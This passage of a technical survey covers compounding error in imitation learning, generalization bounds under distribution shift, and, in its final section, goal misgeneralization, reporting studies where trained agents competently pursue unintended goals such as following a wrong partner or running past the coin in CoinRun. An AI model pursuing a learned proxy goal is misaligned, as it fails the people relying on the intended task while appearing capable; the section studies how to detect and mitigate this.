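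"Feedback in Imitation Learning: The Three Regimes of Covariate Shift" distinguishes easy, "Goldilocks" and hard regimes. In the easy regime, the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy, and enough data drive ε, the learner's error on the expert's states, towards 0. In the Goldilocks regime, the class is too small to contain the expert's policy, but C, the largest ratio of the learner's to the expert's state probabilities, is finite. In the hard regime, the class is also too small and the expert never visits some of the learner's states, so only querying the expert further can guarantee that error grows linearly with the horizon.

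ALICE, a family of methods proposed for this middle regime, uses the original demonstrations and a simulator. One version applies importance weighting, with the learner's states as the target. The weights depend on the policy, which in turn depends on the weights. ALICE can avoid this circularity by training a separate policy for each step. It simulates the policies for steps 1 to t − 1, estimates the weights at step t, and then trains the policy for that step. If the weighted error is ε and the weight estimates are accurate, the extra cost grows like Tε. As in other uses of importance weighting, a large C makes the weighted error hard to estimate.

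Spencer and colleagues also found that common imitation benchmarks belong to the easy regime, where plain cloning performs very well if the policy class is broad enough. High scores on those benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how well a method handles compounding errors in harder tasks.

### When the horizon drops out of the bound

The quadratic bound starts from the error per step. For deterministic policies, we can instead start from q, the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at least once during a whole demonstration. If total cost is always between 0 and R, the same argument as before gives

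J(π) ≤ J(expert) + R·q.

Since q is at most Tε and R is at most T, this implies the old bound. But q itself may not grow with T. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite class Π that contains the expert's policy, and returns a policy that agrees with the expert throughout n demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ,

q ≤ (ln|Π| + ln(1/δ))/n.

For a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, q is at most 0.0017 at any horizon. If the task has a single cost of 0 or 1 at the end, the extra cost is also at most 0.0017. If every step can cost 1, the extra cost is at most 1.7 for T = 1,000. This bound grows linearly with T and requires no queries to the expert.

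Foster, Block and Misra proved in 2024 that behaviour cloning has guarantees of this kind when it minimises log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. Their result also covers policies that act at random, but it requires the class to contain the expert's policy. The bound is independent of the horizon T only if neither the range of the total reward nor the complexity of the class grows with T. The complexity can stay fixed when the policy uses the same parameters at every step, whereas choosing a separate policy for each step multiplies ln|Π| by T. The gap in expected total reward between the expert and the learned policy shrinks like 1/n if the expert is deterministic, but generally only like 1/√n if the expert acts at random.

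Language models also generate long sequences from their own earlier output, and they are commonly trained on text with log loss. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) cites the 2024 result as evidence that longer sequences need not harm imitation in discrete settings such as text. Even without that result, error in discrete problems grows at most polynomially with the horizon. The horizon-free guarantee assumes that the model class contains the process that produced the text, so these results do not settle how errors grow in a particular language model.

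### Exponential growth with continuous actions

These arguments rely on counting exact agreements between learner and expert, which works for words or button presses but fails for a steering angle. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of learning a function whose slope is at most 1 from n exact samples on [0, 1]. The typical error can be as small as about 1/n, yet in the worst case the learned value differs from the true one almost everywhere, so the 0–1 loss is 1. In a control task, such a learner will therefore disagree slightly with the expert at almost every step, and its performance depends on whether these small differences die out.

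The relevant property is stability. Run a system twice, with states x_t and x′_t and actions u_t and u′_t. The system is exponentially incrementally stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that

|x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}| ≤ C·ρ^t·|x_1 − x′_1| + Σ_{k≤t} C·ρ^(t−k)·|u_k − u′_k|

for all starting states and action sequences. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.6, for example, an error of 0.01 in every action can never shift the state by more than 0.025.

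It might seem that errors cannot compound in such a system. But the learner's actions depend on the state, so a deviation can cause larger action errors, which then increase the deviation. A system with a one-dimensional state shows how:

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Next state | 0.6x + u | 0.6x − u |
| Expert's action | −0.5x | 0.5x |
| Next state under its own expert | 0.1x | 0.1x |
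| Next state under the other expert | 1.1x | 1.1x |

Each system is stable without control and more stable under its own expert. Under the other system's expert, a deviation grows from 0.001 to more than 1 after 73 steps. If all demonstrations start at x = 0, they stay there and look the same in both systems, so the learner cannot tell which expert it is copying.

In this small example, the learner could avoid trouble by doing nothing. Simchowitz and colleagues remove this option by constructing pairs of systems in which doing nothing imitates the expert poorly on the demonstrated states. Any simple policy the learner returns either fails to imitate the expert on those states or destabilises one of the two systems. As in the impossibility theorems for classification, the data fit two cases that require different answers.

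Their theorem covers "simple" policies, which look only at the current state, have a smooth average action, and add at most random noise that does not depend on the state. For any whole numbers s ≥ 2 and k ≥ 1, there are tasks with smooth, deterministic experts in which n demonstrations are enough for an error of order ε_n = n^(−s/k) on the expert's states. But for every algorithm that returns simple policies, the extra cost in at least one of these tasks is at least a constant times

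min{ 1.05^T·ε_n , 1/(M·L²) }.

L limits how fast the policy's average action changes with the state, and M limits how fast that rate changes. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 at T = 100 and 17,000 at T = 200. If s = k, so that ε_n = 1/n, every 14 extra steps double the number of demonstrations needed to keep the first term constant.

The theorem applies to any way of using the demonstrations, including offline reinforcement learning, so a better training loss cannot avoid it. Three further results show what matters:

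- **Known dynamics.** A learner that knows how the system responds can restrict itself to policies that keep it stable. The extra cost is then at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the summed action error on the expert's states, or 7.5 times that error for C = L = 1 and ρ = 0.6.
- **Unstable dynamics.** If the system can be unstable without the expert, some tasks force exponential growth on every learner that has only demonstrations, whatever type of policy it uses.
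- **Spread-out demonstrations.** If the expert's data cover a wide enough range of states and the expert keeps the system stable, plain behaviour cloning has limited compounding error.

Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a stable system in which the expert never moved in one particular direction, and measured each policy's largest deviation in that direction. A standard neural network trained with squared loss drifted further and further away. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random values, deviated less, and less still when it executed four or eight actions at a time. Taking random actions or no action gave larger errors at first, but these errors did not accumulate, and both ended with smaller errors than all the learned policies. The system was built to be difficult, so the experiment shows that this kind of failure is possible but not how common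 it is in robotics.

### Action chunks and noisy demonstrations

In action chunking, a policy observes the state, predicts the next ℓ actions and executes them without observing the state in between. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that sufficiently long chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control.

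The two-system example shows the mechanism. Suppose the learner copies the first expert but is in the second system. From a deviation x, it predicts the actions that the first expert would take over the next ℓ steps in the first system: −0.5x, −0.05x and so on. After these actions, the deviation in the second system is

(2·0.6^ℓ − 0.1^ℓ)·x.

For ℓ = 1 this is 1.1x, the unstable case from before. For ℓ = 2 it is 0.71x, and for ℓ = 4 it is 0.26x. The learner still has the wrong policy, but it reacts to its own deviations less often, and the system's natural stability reduces them between reactions.

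Chunking therefore depends on a system that settles by itself. Zhang and colleagues argue that many robots meet this condition in practice, because the learned policy only commands positions and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them. The arm and controller together are stable even if the arm alone is not.

If the system is unstable without the expert, the demonstrations have to change. The paper's second method adds random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations and records how the expert responds. In the two-system example, the noise moves the state away from 0, and the expert's next action shows whether the rule is −0.5x or 0.5x. The noise has the same size in all directions and does not depend on the learner's policy. The method still assumes that the expert can stabilise the system, an assumption that serves the same purpose as recoverability in DAgger.

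Zhang and colleagues conclude that near-optimal imitation in this setting does not require querying the expert repeatedly. Their result is consistent with what Spencer and colleagues describe as the hard regime, where the expert never visits some of the learner's states and the policy class cannot match the expert. Noise gives the learner examples from around the expert's path, and the guarantee is useful only if the policy fits those examples well.

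Their experiments compare the methods on three simulated tasks. On a synthetic stable system, error grew exponentially for policies that observed the state at every step, and chunking reduced it. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, cloning from demonstrations with enough noise did about as well as more complicated methods that collect data in several rounds. On Humanoid, a human-like body, DAgger sometimes did worse than simple noise because its early policies performed poorly, so it collected less useful states. DART, which adapts the noise to the learner's errors, also sometimes did worse because it shaped the noise too aggressively.

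## How large the bounds are for deep networks

For thresholds, the λ bound is loose but usually below 1. For deep networks it is far above 1, for two separate reasons. (T again stands for the target distribution.)

One reason is sample size. The sampling term of the λ bound grows with the VC dimension of the class. With 100,000 unlabelled inputs from each domain and 95% confidence, it has these values:

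| VC dimension | Sampling term |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 |
| 10 million | 198 |

A VC dimension of 10 million is realistic for a deep network. *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (Breitholtz and Johansson, 2023) cites a result that the VC dimension of common networks with p parameters and l layers grows at least like p·l·ln(p/l). For one network tested there, with about a million weights in three layers, this gives 37 million, up to a constant factor. With a VC dimension of 10 million, reducing the sampling term to 1 takes about 7.5 billion inputs from each domain.

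The bounds can also be large with unlimited data, because a network in the class may be able to tell the two domains apart. Suppose one outputs 1 on every target input and 0 on every source input. This network and one that always outputs 0 disagree on every target input and no source input, so half the divergence is 1. The bound is then at least 1 for every model, including one that labels both domains perfectly. This can happen when the source is black-and-white digits and the target is the same digits on coloured photos, since colour alone separates them. If a network can memorise both samples, the estimated divergence reaches its maximum even when there is no shift.

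### PAC-Bayes bounds

The VC dimension is the same whichever network training returns. PAC-Bayes theory replaces it with a quantity that depends on the result of training. Choose a probability distribution P over networks before seeing the data (the prior), and let training produce another distribution Q (the posterior), for example by adding Gaussian noise to the trained weights. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from P. For any γ between 0 and 1 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ over m labelled examples, a network drawn at random from Q has expected error at most

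(1/γ)·(average observed error) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)m).

If P and Q are Gaussians with standard deviation 0.03 in every weight, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2·0.03². Suppose training changes each of a million weights by 0.01, so the distance is 10. With 50,000 examples and γ = ½, the last term is 2.2. If the distance were 1, the term would be 0.02.

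A data-dependent prior shortens this distance. One trains the network briefly on part of the labelled data and centres P on the resulting weights, then continues training on all the data to get Q. The bound remains valid if the observed error is measured only on examples not used to choose P.

### Four bounds on two image tasks

Breitholtz and Johansson surveyed 25 papers with bounds for learners that have no target labels. None of the papers computed the value of its whole bound, and 22 of the bounds contain a term that nobody can estimate without target labels. Many of the bounds also contain a maximum over all networks in the class, which training can only approximate from below.

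They chose four approaches that looked computable and put all of them in PAC-Bayes form. They took two existing bounds from Germain and colleagues and adapted the other two from earlier results.

| Bound | How it accounts for the shift | What made it loose |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Adds the changes, from source to target, in how often two random networks disagree and in how often both are wrong | The KL term and a term that needs target labels |
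| Multiplicative | Multiplies the rate at which two random networks are both wrong on the source by the largest importance weight | The largest weight, which multiplies both this rate and the KL term |
| Importance weighting | Gives each source error its own weight | The KL term, multiplied by the largest weight |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | Adds a kernel-based distance between the two input distributions | That distance, which training the network cannot change |

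One task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Both domains mixed MNIST with MNIST-M, which puts the digits on coloured photos, but in different proportions for each digit. The other task was to recognise chest X-rays with no abnormal finding. The source combined CheXpert with a fifth of ChestX-ray14, and the target was the rest of ChestX-ray14. Breitholtz and Johansson used a small convolutional network (LeNet-5), a fully connected network and the larger ResNet50, and repeated most experiments with five random seeds.

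With ordinary priors, all four bounds were vacuous on both tasks. Data-dependent priors made them much tighter, and some fell well below 1. The additive bound was the lowest, but it includes the term that depends on target labels, which the researchers supplied for the analysis. The importance-weighting bound was only slightly higher and was the tightest that a user could compute.

The conditions were unusually favourable. Both tasks satisfied covariate shift and overlap by construction, and Breitholtz and Johansson used the exact weights, the largest of which was about 11. In the X-ray task, the weight is about 11 for source images from ChestX-ray14 and 0 for all others, so the weighted source error is the error on about 22,400 labelled images from the same collection as the target. In a real application, the weights would have to be estimated, which would add an error that the bound does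 not cover.

The shift made the sampling problem worse, because a KL term of 0.02 becomes 0.22 when multiplied by 11. In the multiplicative bound, the factor of 11 also applies to source errors on inputs that are rare in the target. If two random networks are both wrong on 5% of the source, those errors alone add at least 0.55 to the bound.

While the KL term was still small, the unobservable term could make up most of the additive bound. As training continued, the posterior moved away from the prior and the KL term came to dominate. The guarantee also applies to a network drawn at random from Q, so it does not directly cover the single network someone would deploy.

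**More than two labels.** The PAC-Bayes bounds of Germain and colleagues apply only to two labels. Sicilia, Atwell and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners*, prove one for any number of labels. With m unlabelled target inputs, the expected target error of a network drawn from Q is at most

err_Ŝ(Q) + D̂ + λ̂ + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

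Here err_Ŝ(Q) is the average observed source error, and λ̂ is the smallest sum of errors that any one model in the class makes on the two samples. D̂ is the discrepancy between the two samples with one network h fixed, averaged over h drawn from Q.

When researchers have target labels, λ̂ is easier to measure than λ. But if the class can memorise both samples, λ̂ is 0 whatever the true labels are. In that case, some model also agrees with h on every source example and disagrees with it on every target example, so D̂ is 1 and the bound is vacuous. Sicilia and colleagues approximated the divergence by training a network on a substitute loss, and applied their methods to more than 12,000 models on five groups of data sets. Such approximations are useful for comparing models, but they are not guaranteed upper bounds.

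### Searching for a critic that disagrees

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, get much smaller numbers by adding an assumption. They fix the trained network h and define its disagreement discrepancy with another model h′ as

Δ(h, h′) = err_T(h, h′) − err_S(h, h′),

the amount by which the two disagree more often on the target than on the source. If h′ were the true labelling function, Δ would be exactly the rise in error from source to target. The method has three steps:

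1. Train a second model, the critic, to agree with h on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs.
2. Measure Δ between h and the critic on held-out data.
3. Add the observed source error of h and a sampling term.

With n_S source and n_T target inputs, the sampling term is √( (n_S + 4n_T)·ln(1/δ)/(2·n_S·n_T) ). For 10,000 of each and δ = 0.01, it is only 0.03. The term contains no VC dimension because Δ is measured on data not used to train the critic.

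The bound assumes that the true labelling function has no larger discrepancy with h than the critic does. This holds automatically if the true function is among the possible critics and the search finds the best one. But a very flexible critic could separate the domains and drive Δ to 1. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore allow only linear critics, which use either the network's internal features or its logits (the final scores for each label). They argue that because the true labels are not chosen to make h fail, some simple critic should have at least as large a discrepancy with h as the true function does. Apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, so confirming it for a given network would require target labels.

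In the running example, with source [0, 1], target [0.5, 1] and true threshold 0.6, the worst critic for h_0.62 is h_1, with Δ = 0.38. The bound is 0.40, lower than the λ bound of 0.52 but still ten times the true error.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image data sets with several training methods. In the table, "held" means the true error was no higher than the predicted error. Each cell gives the result for non-adversarial methods, including ordinary training, first, then the result for domain-adversarial training.

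| Method | Held | Average distance from true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Critic on features | 100% / 100% | 0.28 / 0.19 |
| Critic on logits | 98.9% / 75.0% | 0.15 / 0.09 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 30.0% / 18.3% | 0.07 / 0.08 |
| Average confidence | 12.2% / 1.7% | 0.11 / 0.11 |

The last two methods use the network's own confidence to estimate its accuracy. They are designed to predict accuracy rather than give an upper bound on error, so one would expect them to overestimate accuracy about half the time, but they did so in most cases.

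The drop to 75% occurs because domain-adversarial training removes differences between source and target features, and a critic needs such differences to disagree with h on only one domain. If alignment has given target inputs the wrong labels, the critic may be unable to reveal the error. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this failure from their assumption.

The method also assumes that both domains have the same labelling function. If the inputs stay uniform on [0, 1] while the true threshold moves from 0.6 to 0.8, every critic has Δ = 0. The bound for h_0.6 is 0 plus sampling error, but its true error is 0.2. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) states a version for different labelling functions, and it contains λ again.

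Researchers have since disagreed about whether the original critics were too harsh or too lenient. Mishra and Liu consider them too harsh where source and target overlap, so they give less weight to disagreement on target inputs that a domain classifier cannot easily distinguish from source inputs. With logits and non-adversarial training, this cut the average gap between the bound and true accuracy from 0.15 to 0.12, but it also reduced the share of cases in which the bound held from 98.9% to 93.4%.

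Their theorem also assumes that, within the overlap, h's errors make up no more of the target than of the source. This assumption fails in the running example. The overlap is [0.5, 1], where the errors of h_0.62 make up 0.02 of the source and 0.04 of the target. Ignoring sampling error, the theorem's formula gives 0.02, half the true error.

*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the loss Rosenfeld and Garg used to train the critic can make it disagree too little. To maximise Δ, the critic should disagree with h wherever the target density exceeds the source density. With ten labels, however, the loss favours agreement wherever the source density is more than about 0.56 times the target density. Where the ratio of source to target density is between about 0.56 and 1, training therefore pushes the critic to agree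 with h when it should disagree, and the bound is too low.

Marchant and colleagues give a loss without this flaw. Across 130 combinations of shift and model, it found the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of cases. But with either loss, the true error exceeded the bound more often than δ allows when δ was small. Since a better search did not remove these violations, the cause may be the assumption itself or the restriction to linear critics.

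### Predicting target accuracy from a line

A bound limits how much accuracy can fall, but it does not predict the actual drop. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the source and target accuracy of more than 3,000 models. It transformed both with the probit function, which converts an accuracy a into the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability a. On many data sets, the transformed accuracies lay almost exactly on a straight line. Changing the architecture, the training time or the amount of source data only moved models along the line.

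For CIFAR-10.1, a new test set that closely follows the design of the image benchmark CIFAR-10, the line has slope 0.842 and intercept −0.216. A model with 95% accuracy on the source should have about 88% on the target, and one with 90% should have about 81%. Adaptation bounds do not predict this pattern because they only limit how far the target accuracy can be from the source accuracy.

Fitting this line requires target labels. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) instead used how often two networks agree, which can be measured on unlabelled inputs. When accuracy followed a line, agreement between pairs of networks also followed a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. For CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line predicts 89% where the accuracy line predicts 88%. The match did not hold for models other than neural networks, such as random forests.

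| Target data | Fit of the accuracy line (R²) | Average prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 1.1 points |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.997 | 2.1 points |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.999 | 3.9 points |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.998 | 1.3 points |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.738 | 5.0 points |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 0.263 | 5.5 points |

On the last two data sets, agreement did not follow a line either, which would have warned a user without target labels. No theorem guarantees this warning, which is based on past experience with such data sets. If only the labels change, agreement is the same on source and target, so the method predicts no loss of accuracy.

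The known failures of the accuracy line are large. On the tissue slides, Miller and colleagues found models with 95% source accuracy whose target accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. The line also fit poorly when Gaussian noise was added to CIFAR-10 images, with an R² of 0.44. When the noise had the same covariance as the images, R² rose to 0.93.

Higher source accuracy can even accompany lower target accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes networks trained on digits whose colour was weakly correlated with the label. Networks with higher source accuracy also had higher target accuracy when the training labels contained little noise, but lower target accuracy when the labels contained enough noise. A similar reversal occurred on satellite images, but not when training stopped before the networks had fitted the noisy labels.

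Miller and colleagues prove that the line holds in a simple model, with deviations that shrink like 1/√d. The two classes are Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, and the shift moves their centres in a random direction that does not depend on the classifier. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed classifier's weights, so this movement hardly affects accuracy. The relation can be far from linear if someone who knows the classifiers chooses the direction.

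### Large pretrained models

Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights may make the same mistakes, and their agreement then makes target accuracy look too high. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests three ways of making the models differ: random starting weights for the final layer, different orders of the training data, and different subsets of the data. Only random starting weights reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. For the image model CLIP on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average relative prediction error was 15% with random starting weights, 37% with different orders and 36% with different subsets.

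The method also worked for language models on text classification and on questions answered by a passage in a given text. But the main language experiments used GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M, which are tiny by 2026 standards. Mishra and Liu tested their bound on one language data set, using features from BERT. They left large language models to future work because disagreement is harder to define for free text, where two correct answers can differ in every word.

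### Do vacuous bounds still guide design?

A common defence of vacuous bounds is that they show what to change even if their values are useless. For example, the formula that Blitzer and colleagues tested on product reviews predicted fairly well how much weight to give source and target data. Domain-adversarial training, which also came from the λ bound, has often raised accuracy.

The same reasoning led people to align features in cases where doing so raised target error. Changing the features also changes λ, which nobody can measure, so the measurable terms alone can rank the options wrongly. Those terms can still rank different weights on source reviews, because changing the weight doesn't affect λ.

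A loose term may mislead even when a user can measure it. Breitholtz and Johansson tested whether their bounds could be used to decide when to stop training. The bounds usually reached their minimum at a different point from the target error, because the KL term kept growing while the network was still improving. The bounds tended to be lower for architectures that performed better, but they consider three networks too few to settle whether the bounds help in choosing a model.

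Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, use the theory more cautiously, to decide which problems local data can fix when someone installs a public driving or robot model on their own machine. They cite the bound for mixed source and target labels to argue that local data can reduce the effect of a change in scenery or driving behaviour. They check sensors and response time first, because local data cannot supply what the cameras do not capture or make a slow model respond in time. On a full-scale vehicle, the factory camera failed the sensor check, and the response-time check ruled out the two models with the highest benchmark scores. They also tested a fine-tuned model by driving the vehicle with it. The model had improved on recorded data but failed the driving test, so they did not release it.

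## What a bound on loss says about a learned goal

For deep networks, most of the bounds in the last section are too large to guarantee anything. Even a small bound would limit only the model's average loss on the intended task. A model that has lost its skills and a model that uses them for an unintended goal can have the same average loss.

### Two kinds of failure

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that can fail in both ways. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at first, and it gets a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner bot often visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it.

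When the researchers flip the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map, which is an example of capability misgeneralization. The agent shows goal misgeneralization when they replace its partner with one that visits the spheres in a wrong order. It skilfully steers around obstacles to follow the partner, collects repeated penalties, and scores far worse than an agent that acts at random.

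*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) formally defines goal misgeneralization for agents that learn from rewards. The definition compares two explanations of an agent's path: a mixture of agents that each pursue some goal, and a mixture of fixed rules that turn observations into actions without regard to any goal. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment but its paths are more probable under the first mixture than under the second.

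One test of the definition used constructed paths through a 20 × 20 grid. For a path to the place where the goal had been in training, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-directed agent produced it. For a path that mostly wandered at random from an unfamiliar start, the probability was 0.0674.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization in a way that also covers models trained without rewards. In their definition, a model is capable of a task if a little tuning makes it do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent only with some other goal.

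The distinction between capability misgeneralization and goal misgeneralization matters because a remedy for one can worsen the other. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans by predicting the results of its actions and rating them with a learned reward model. Better predictions reduce capability misgeneralization, but if the reward model is biased, they also make the policy more competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

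### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The network's only input was the screen pixels. Its only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level.

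The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. It generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin still hits it by accident in many levels, so its success rate should be compared with a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that switched at random between three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The researchers think the difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles. In one level, their agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it.

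Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and also made the coin invisible, which hardly changed the agent's average reward.

More varied training largely prevents the failure. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In Shah and colleagues' replication, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. The network could therefore learn the intended behaviour, but running to the end earned the same reward in the original levels.

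The other kind of failure can occur in the same game. The agent lost its skills when Langosco and colleagues changed the contrast of the images it saw.

### Different failures with equal loss

A simplified version of the game makes the comparison exact. In each level, a policy chooses once between running to the end, climbing to a ledge and staying put. Its loss is 0 if it gets the coin and 1 if it misses. The coin is always at the end in the source, but in the target it is at the end in half the levels and on the ledge in the rest.

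The class contains three policies. All of them run to the end when the coin is there, but they behave differently when it is on the ledge.

| Policy | Choice when the coin is on the ledge | Source loss | λ bound on target loss | Target loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker | Climbs to the ledge | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Runner | Runs to the end | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stumbler | Stays put | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The λ bound also holds with three choices, because its proof only uses how often policies disagree. Any two of these policies agree on every source level and disagree on every ledge level, so half the divergence is 0.5. The seeker makes no mistakes in either domain, so λ is 0. The bound is therefore 0.5 for each policy. Fixing the trained policy in the discrepancy, as some later bounds do, also gives 0.5.

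For the runner and the stumbler, the bound equals the true loss. It still cannot show that one of them has kept its skills and the other has not. The general argument runs as follows:

1. A transfer bound limits the expected target loss, which is an average over target tasks.
2. In each task, the loss measures how far the result falls short of the intended one. It does not record what the policy achieved instead.
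3. A policy that skilfully achieves something unintended and one that achieves nothing can therefore have the same loss in every task, as the runner and the stumbler do.
4. The terms of the bound depend on source loss, on the two distributions and on how often models disagree with each other or with the labels. A disagreement counts the same whether it comes from skill or from confusion.
5. So even an exact bound on the loss cannot identify the kind of failure.

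In other examples, a term that depends on the trained policy may differ between two policies with equal loss. The difference would measure how much other models disagree with each policy, not the goal each policy learned.

The CoinRun results are close to the simplified case. If missing the coin counts as a loss of 1, the trained agent had a target loss of 0.409 and the program that made random rightward moves had one of 0.445, although the trained agent was far more skilled.

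Bounds for reinforcement learning have the same limitation. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) gives a bound with separate terms for changes in the starting states, the way the environment responds and the reward function. All three terms add to a limit on one number, the gap between a policy's risk in training and its risk in deployment.

A loss that measures harm could distinguish some cases. In the game with the spheres, following the wrong partner does more harm than standing still. But someone has to decide in advance how harmful each result is, and averaging can still hide the difference. A policy that causes 10 units of harm in 1% of tasks has the same average as one that causes 0.1 units in every task.

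### What a small bound would rule out

Suppose a bound showed that a policy's target loss in the simplified game is at most 0.01. The policy would then miss the coin in at most 2% of the ledge levels, since these make up half the target. This would rule out the runner, the stumbler and any other policy that often ran past the coin. For any loss between 0 and 1, an average of at most 0.01 means that at most 2% of tasks can have a loss of 0.5 or more.

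A tight bound with the right loss would therefore rule out frequent failures of both kinds on the target distribution, even if nobody knew which kind to look for. It would not rule them out on other distributions. The runner has a loss of 0 on the source and would also have a loss of 0 on any target where the coin was always at the end.

An average loss of 0.001 over a million tasks still allows a thousand complete failures. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a driving model trained to imitate people. Because hazards are rare, a small improvement on ordinary roads can outweigh dangerous responses to hazards in the average loss.

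Suppose hazards make up one situation in a thousand. Model A has a loss of 0.10 on ordinary roads and 0.50 in hazards, while model B has 0.11 and 0.01. A's average loss is about 0.100 and B's is about 0.110, so A looks better, although its loss in hazards is 50 times B's. In long tasks, small errors at each step may also add up, as they do in imitation learning.

A guarantee about a loss applies to the intended goal only if the loss captures that goal. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that many people roll slowly through stop signs, although the law requires a full stop. A model that imitates these drivers perfectly has a low imitation loss but breaks the law.

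**The unknown λ.** In the simplified game, λ is 0 because the class includes the seeker. Without the seeker, the class would contain only the runner and the stumbler, λ would be 0.5 and the bound would be 1. As in the earlier examples, nobody can estimate λ without target rewards. In CoinRun, training with randomly placed coins showed that one policy can do well in both domains, but this experiment used rewards from levels like those in the test.

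### Measuring a second loss

If developers suspect a particular unintended goal, they can measure a second loss for it. In the simplified game, this proxy loss is 1 when the policy fails to reach the end and 0 when it succeeds. The following table gives both losses on the target. It also includes a policy that always runs to the tallest wall, which is at the end in all levels except the ledge levels, where it is in the middle.

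| Policy | Intended loss | Proxy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Seeker | 0 | 0.5 |
| Runner | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stumbler | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wall-seeker | 0.5 | 0.5 |

High loss on the intended goal and low loss on a proxy goal indicate that an agent has learned the wrong goal. But this test can only detect a goal that someone has thought of. An agent that competently pursues some other goal, such as reaching a wall, can have high loss on both measures, just as an incompetent agent does, so high loss on both is not proof of incompetence.

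The proxy task must also be hard enough that success takes skill. A policy that never moves has a low loss for "avoid all enemies" in many levels, but this is weak evidence of its goal. Shah and colleagues therefore required their examples to include a non-trivial task on which the model does almost as well as possible.

A transfer bound cannot replace these measurements. It could show that the proxy loss is low, but the test also needs evidence that the intended loss is high, and an upper bound cannot show that.

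Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues used a test of this kind in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They trained agents in three simple grid worlds. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top-left corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, some agents earned little reward for reaching it but would have earned a high reward if the reward had been for reaching the corner. The researchers took this as a sign of goal misgeneralization.

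The two losses can also show intermediate cases. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields available for protection. Monsters were almost always present during its 25-step training episodes. In 200-step tests, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters early, which made shields useless. The agent trained on short episodes still collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained on long episodes, but it did not ignore apples completely.

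Researchers could choose the second loss more easily if they knew which goals agents tend to learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to predict an agent's later choices from its training history, using agents trained on one or two coloured shapes in turn.

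Unlabelled target inputs can also suggest candidate reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues recorded what happened in 50 CoinRun test levels, without any reward information. Their algorithm then produced two candidates, one for reaching the end of the level and one for getting the coin. After a person picked the right one, further training on that estimated reward raised the success rate from 59.13% to 71.70%. The result comes from a company's report on its own proprietary algorithm and covers only one game.

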